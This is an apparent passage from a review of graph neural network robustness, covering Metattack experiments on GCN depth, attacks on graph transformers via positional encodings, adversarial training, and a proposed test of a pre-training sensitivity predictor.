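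Wu and colleagues compared GCNs with two, three and four layers after Metattack had changed 5 per cent of the edges. With the same training data, accuracy on Cora rose from two layers to three and then fell. When they added training data along with layers, accuracy rose with depth on all four graphs, but this comparison does not separate the effect of depth from that of the extra labels. Perturbations designed on a shallower GCN also harmed deeper GCNs more than perturbations designed on the deeper GCNs themselves. The attack search may therefore work less well on deep models, which would make them appear more robust than they are.

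They also looked for structural signs of harmful edges. The edges that Metattack changed had a mean betweenness (the share of shortest paths that use an edge) of 0.0037, almost three times that of the clean edges. But randomly changed edges had nearly the same value, 0.0036, and did much less damage. Betweenness may help detect that someone has altered a graph, but it does not predict how much harm an edge does.

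### Graph transformers

In a graph transformer, every node can combine data from every other node, using learned weights. The model receives the graph's structure mainly through positional encodings, which are extra inputs that describe each node's place in the graph. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* covers five graph transformers. Graphormer uses node degrees and shortest-path distances, GRIT uses random walks, SAN and GPS use Laplacian eigenvectors, and Polynormer has no encodings but begins with layers in which nodes attend only to their neighbours.

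One changed edge can alter the encodings of many nodes. In the two-triangle graph, deleting edge 1–2 changes one of the 15 shortest-path distances, adding edge 1–5 changes three, and deleting the bridge changes nine. One can count these changes before training, but their effect on Graphormer is unknown until training ends, because the model learns a separate number for each distance. That number raises or lowers the attention between two nodes that far apart.

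Degrees and distances take only whole-number values, so an attacker cannot follow a gradient through them. The paper replaces the steps that use them with continuous versions that agree with the original model on every real graph, and searches for harmful edges in an evasion setting. The attacks on two fake-news datasets added accounts from other discussions to each graph of retweets. Changing 2 per cent of the edges in this way could halve a model's accuracy. On one of the datasets, GossipCop, random rewiring without new accounts left accuracy above 90 per cent.

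No type of model was always the most robust. On the fake-news data, a GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers, although SAN was also surprisingly robust. On CLUSTER, a set of generated graphs with six communities each, all the transformers were more robust than the GCN and two attention networks at budgets up to 5 per cent. Only one node per community in CLUSTER has a label, and most of the harmful changes involved those nodes, which anyone could have identified as weak points before training.

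SAN may be less robust than it appears under attacks designed for it. On a dataset of Reddit discussions, perturbations designed for a GCN harmed SAN more than those designed for SAN itself.

Adversarial training, with no other change, took Graphormer from one of the least robust models to far more robust than a GCN trained the same way. The GCN hardly benefited. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that Graphormer learns which nodes to attend to, while a GCN's weights between nodes are fixed by the nodes' degrees.

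### What one knows before training

The table separates what is available before training from what is not.

| Information | Available before training? | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Yes, though it may contain errors | Degrees, spectrum, bridges, distances |
| Node data | Usually | The matrix K |
| Filter | Yes for a GCN, SGC or GIN; only partly for models that learn attention | The change E_g for any given perturbation |
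| Learned weights | No | The size and direction of the movement, and the decision boundaries |
| Labels | A few | Homophily, and whether a movement leads towards the right class |
| Perturbation | At most its kind and budget | Which edges change |

When K comes from the graph's own node data, as in the Cora experiment, the formula gives the filter's actual movement for those data. It is a forecast only when the data or the perturbation is still unknown.

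For random errors, one can estimate sensitivity by averaging over the possible perturbations. If each edge is missing with probability 0.1 and the data are independent with variance 1, the expected squared change under the adjacency filter is 0.2 times the number of edges. Correlation between neighbours increases the expected change. At a node with 20 neighbours whose data have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, it is 3.9 instead of 2. Attackers do not choose edges at random, so this average is of little use for estimating the effect of an attack.

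### A test of prediction

Zhang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, Ennadir and colleagues, and *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* all measure how particular perturbations affect particular models. None fixes a predictor in advance and tests it on graphs that were not used to design it. Colakoglu came closer, but the trends from generated graphs failed to rank three citation networks. Wu and colleagues call for measures of robustness that do not depend on a specific attack.

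A suitable predictor would be the expected squared change of the filter divided by the expected squared length of its output, averaged over random perturbations of a stated kind and budget. Without the division, large graphs and filters that do not normalise would score high merely because their outputs are large. Researchers would publish the formula and its predicted ranking before training any model.

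Researchers would then need many graphs in which homophily, mean degree and the spread of degrees vary independently, as generators such as GraphUniverse allow, along with real graphs from several fields. They should train each architecture on every graph, using several sets of starting weights and several training lengths. This would show how much of the variation in sensitivity comes from the graph and how much from the model. If sensitivity varies as much between training runs on the same graph as it does between graphs, no predictor based on the graph can do well.

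Researchers should measure both the relative change in the output and the loss of accuracy, under random changes to the graph and under attacks designed for each model. They should set budgets both as a fixed number of changes per node and as a fixed share of the edges.

The most important baseline is mean degree alone, which takes seconds to calculate. The formula would have to rank unseen graphs better than mean degree does, for each architecture separately and with the same budget. If it ranked them better by change in output but not by accuracy, it would still be useful for choosing a filter or finding fragile edges, but it could not guarantee that predictions will stay correct.
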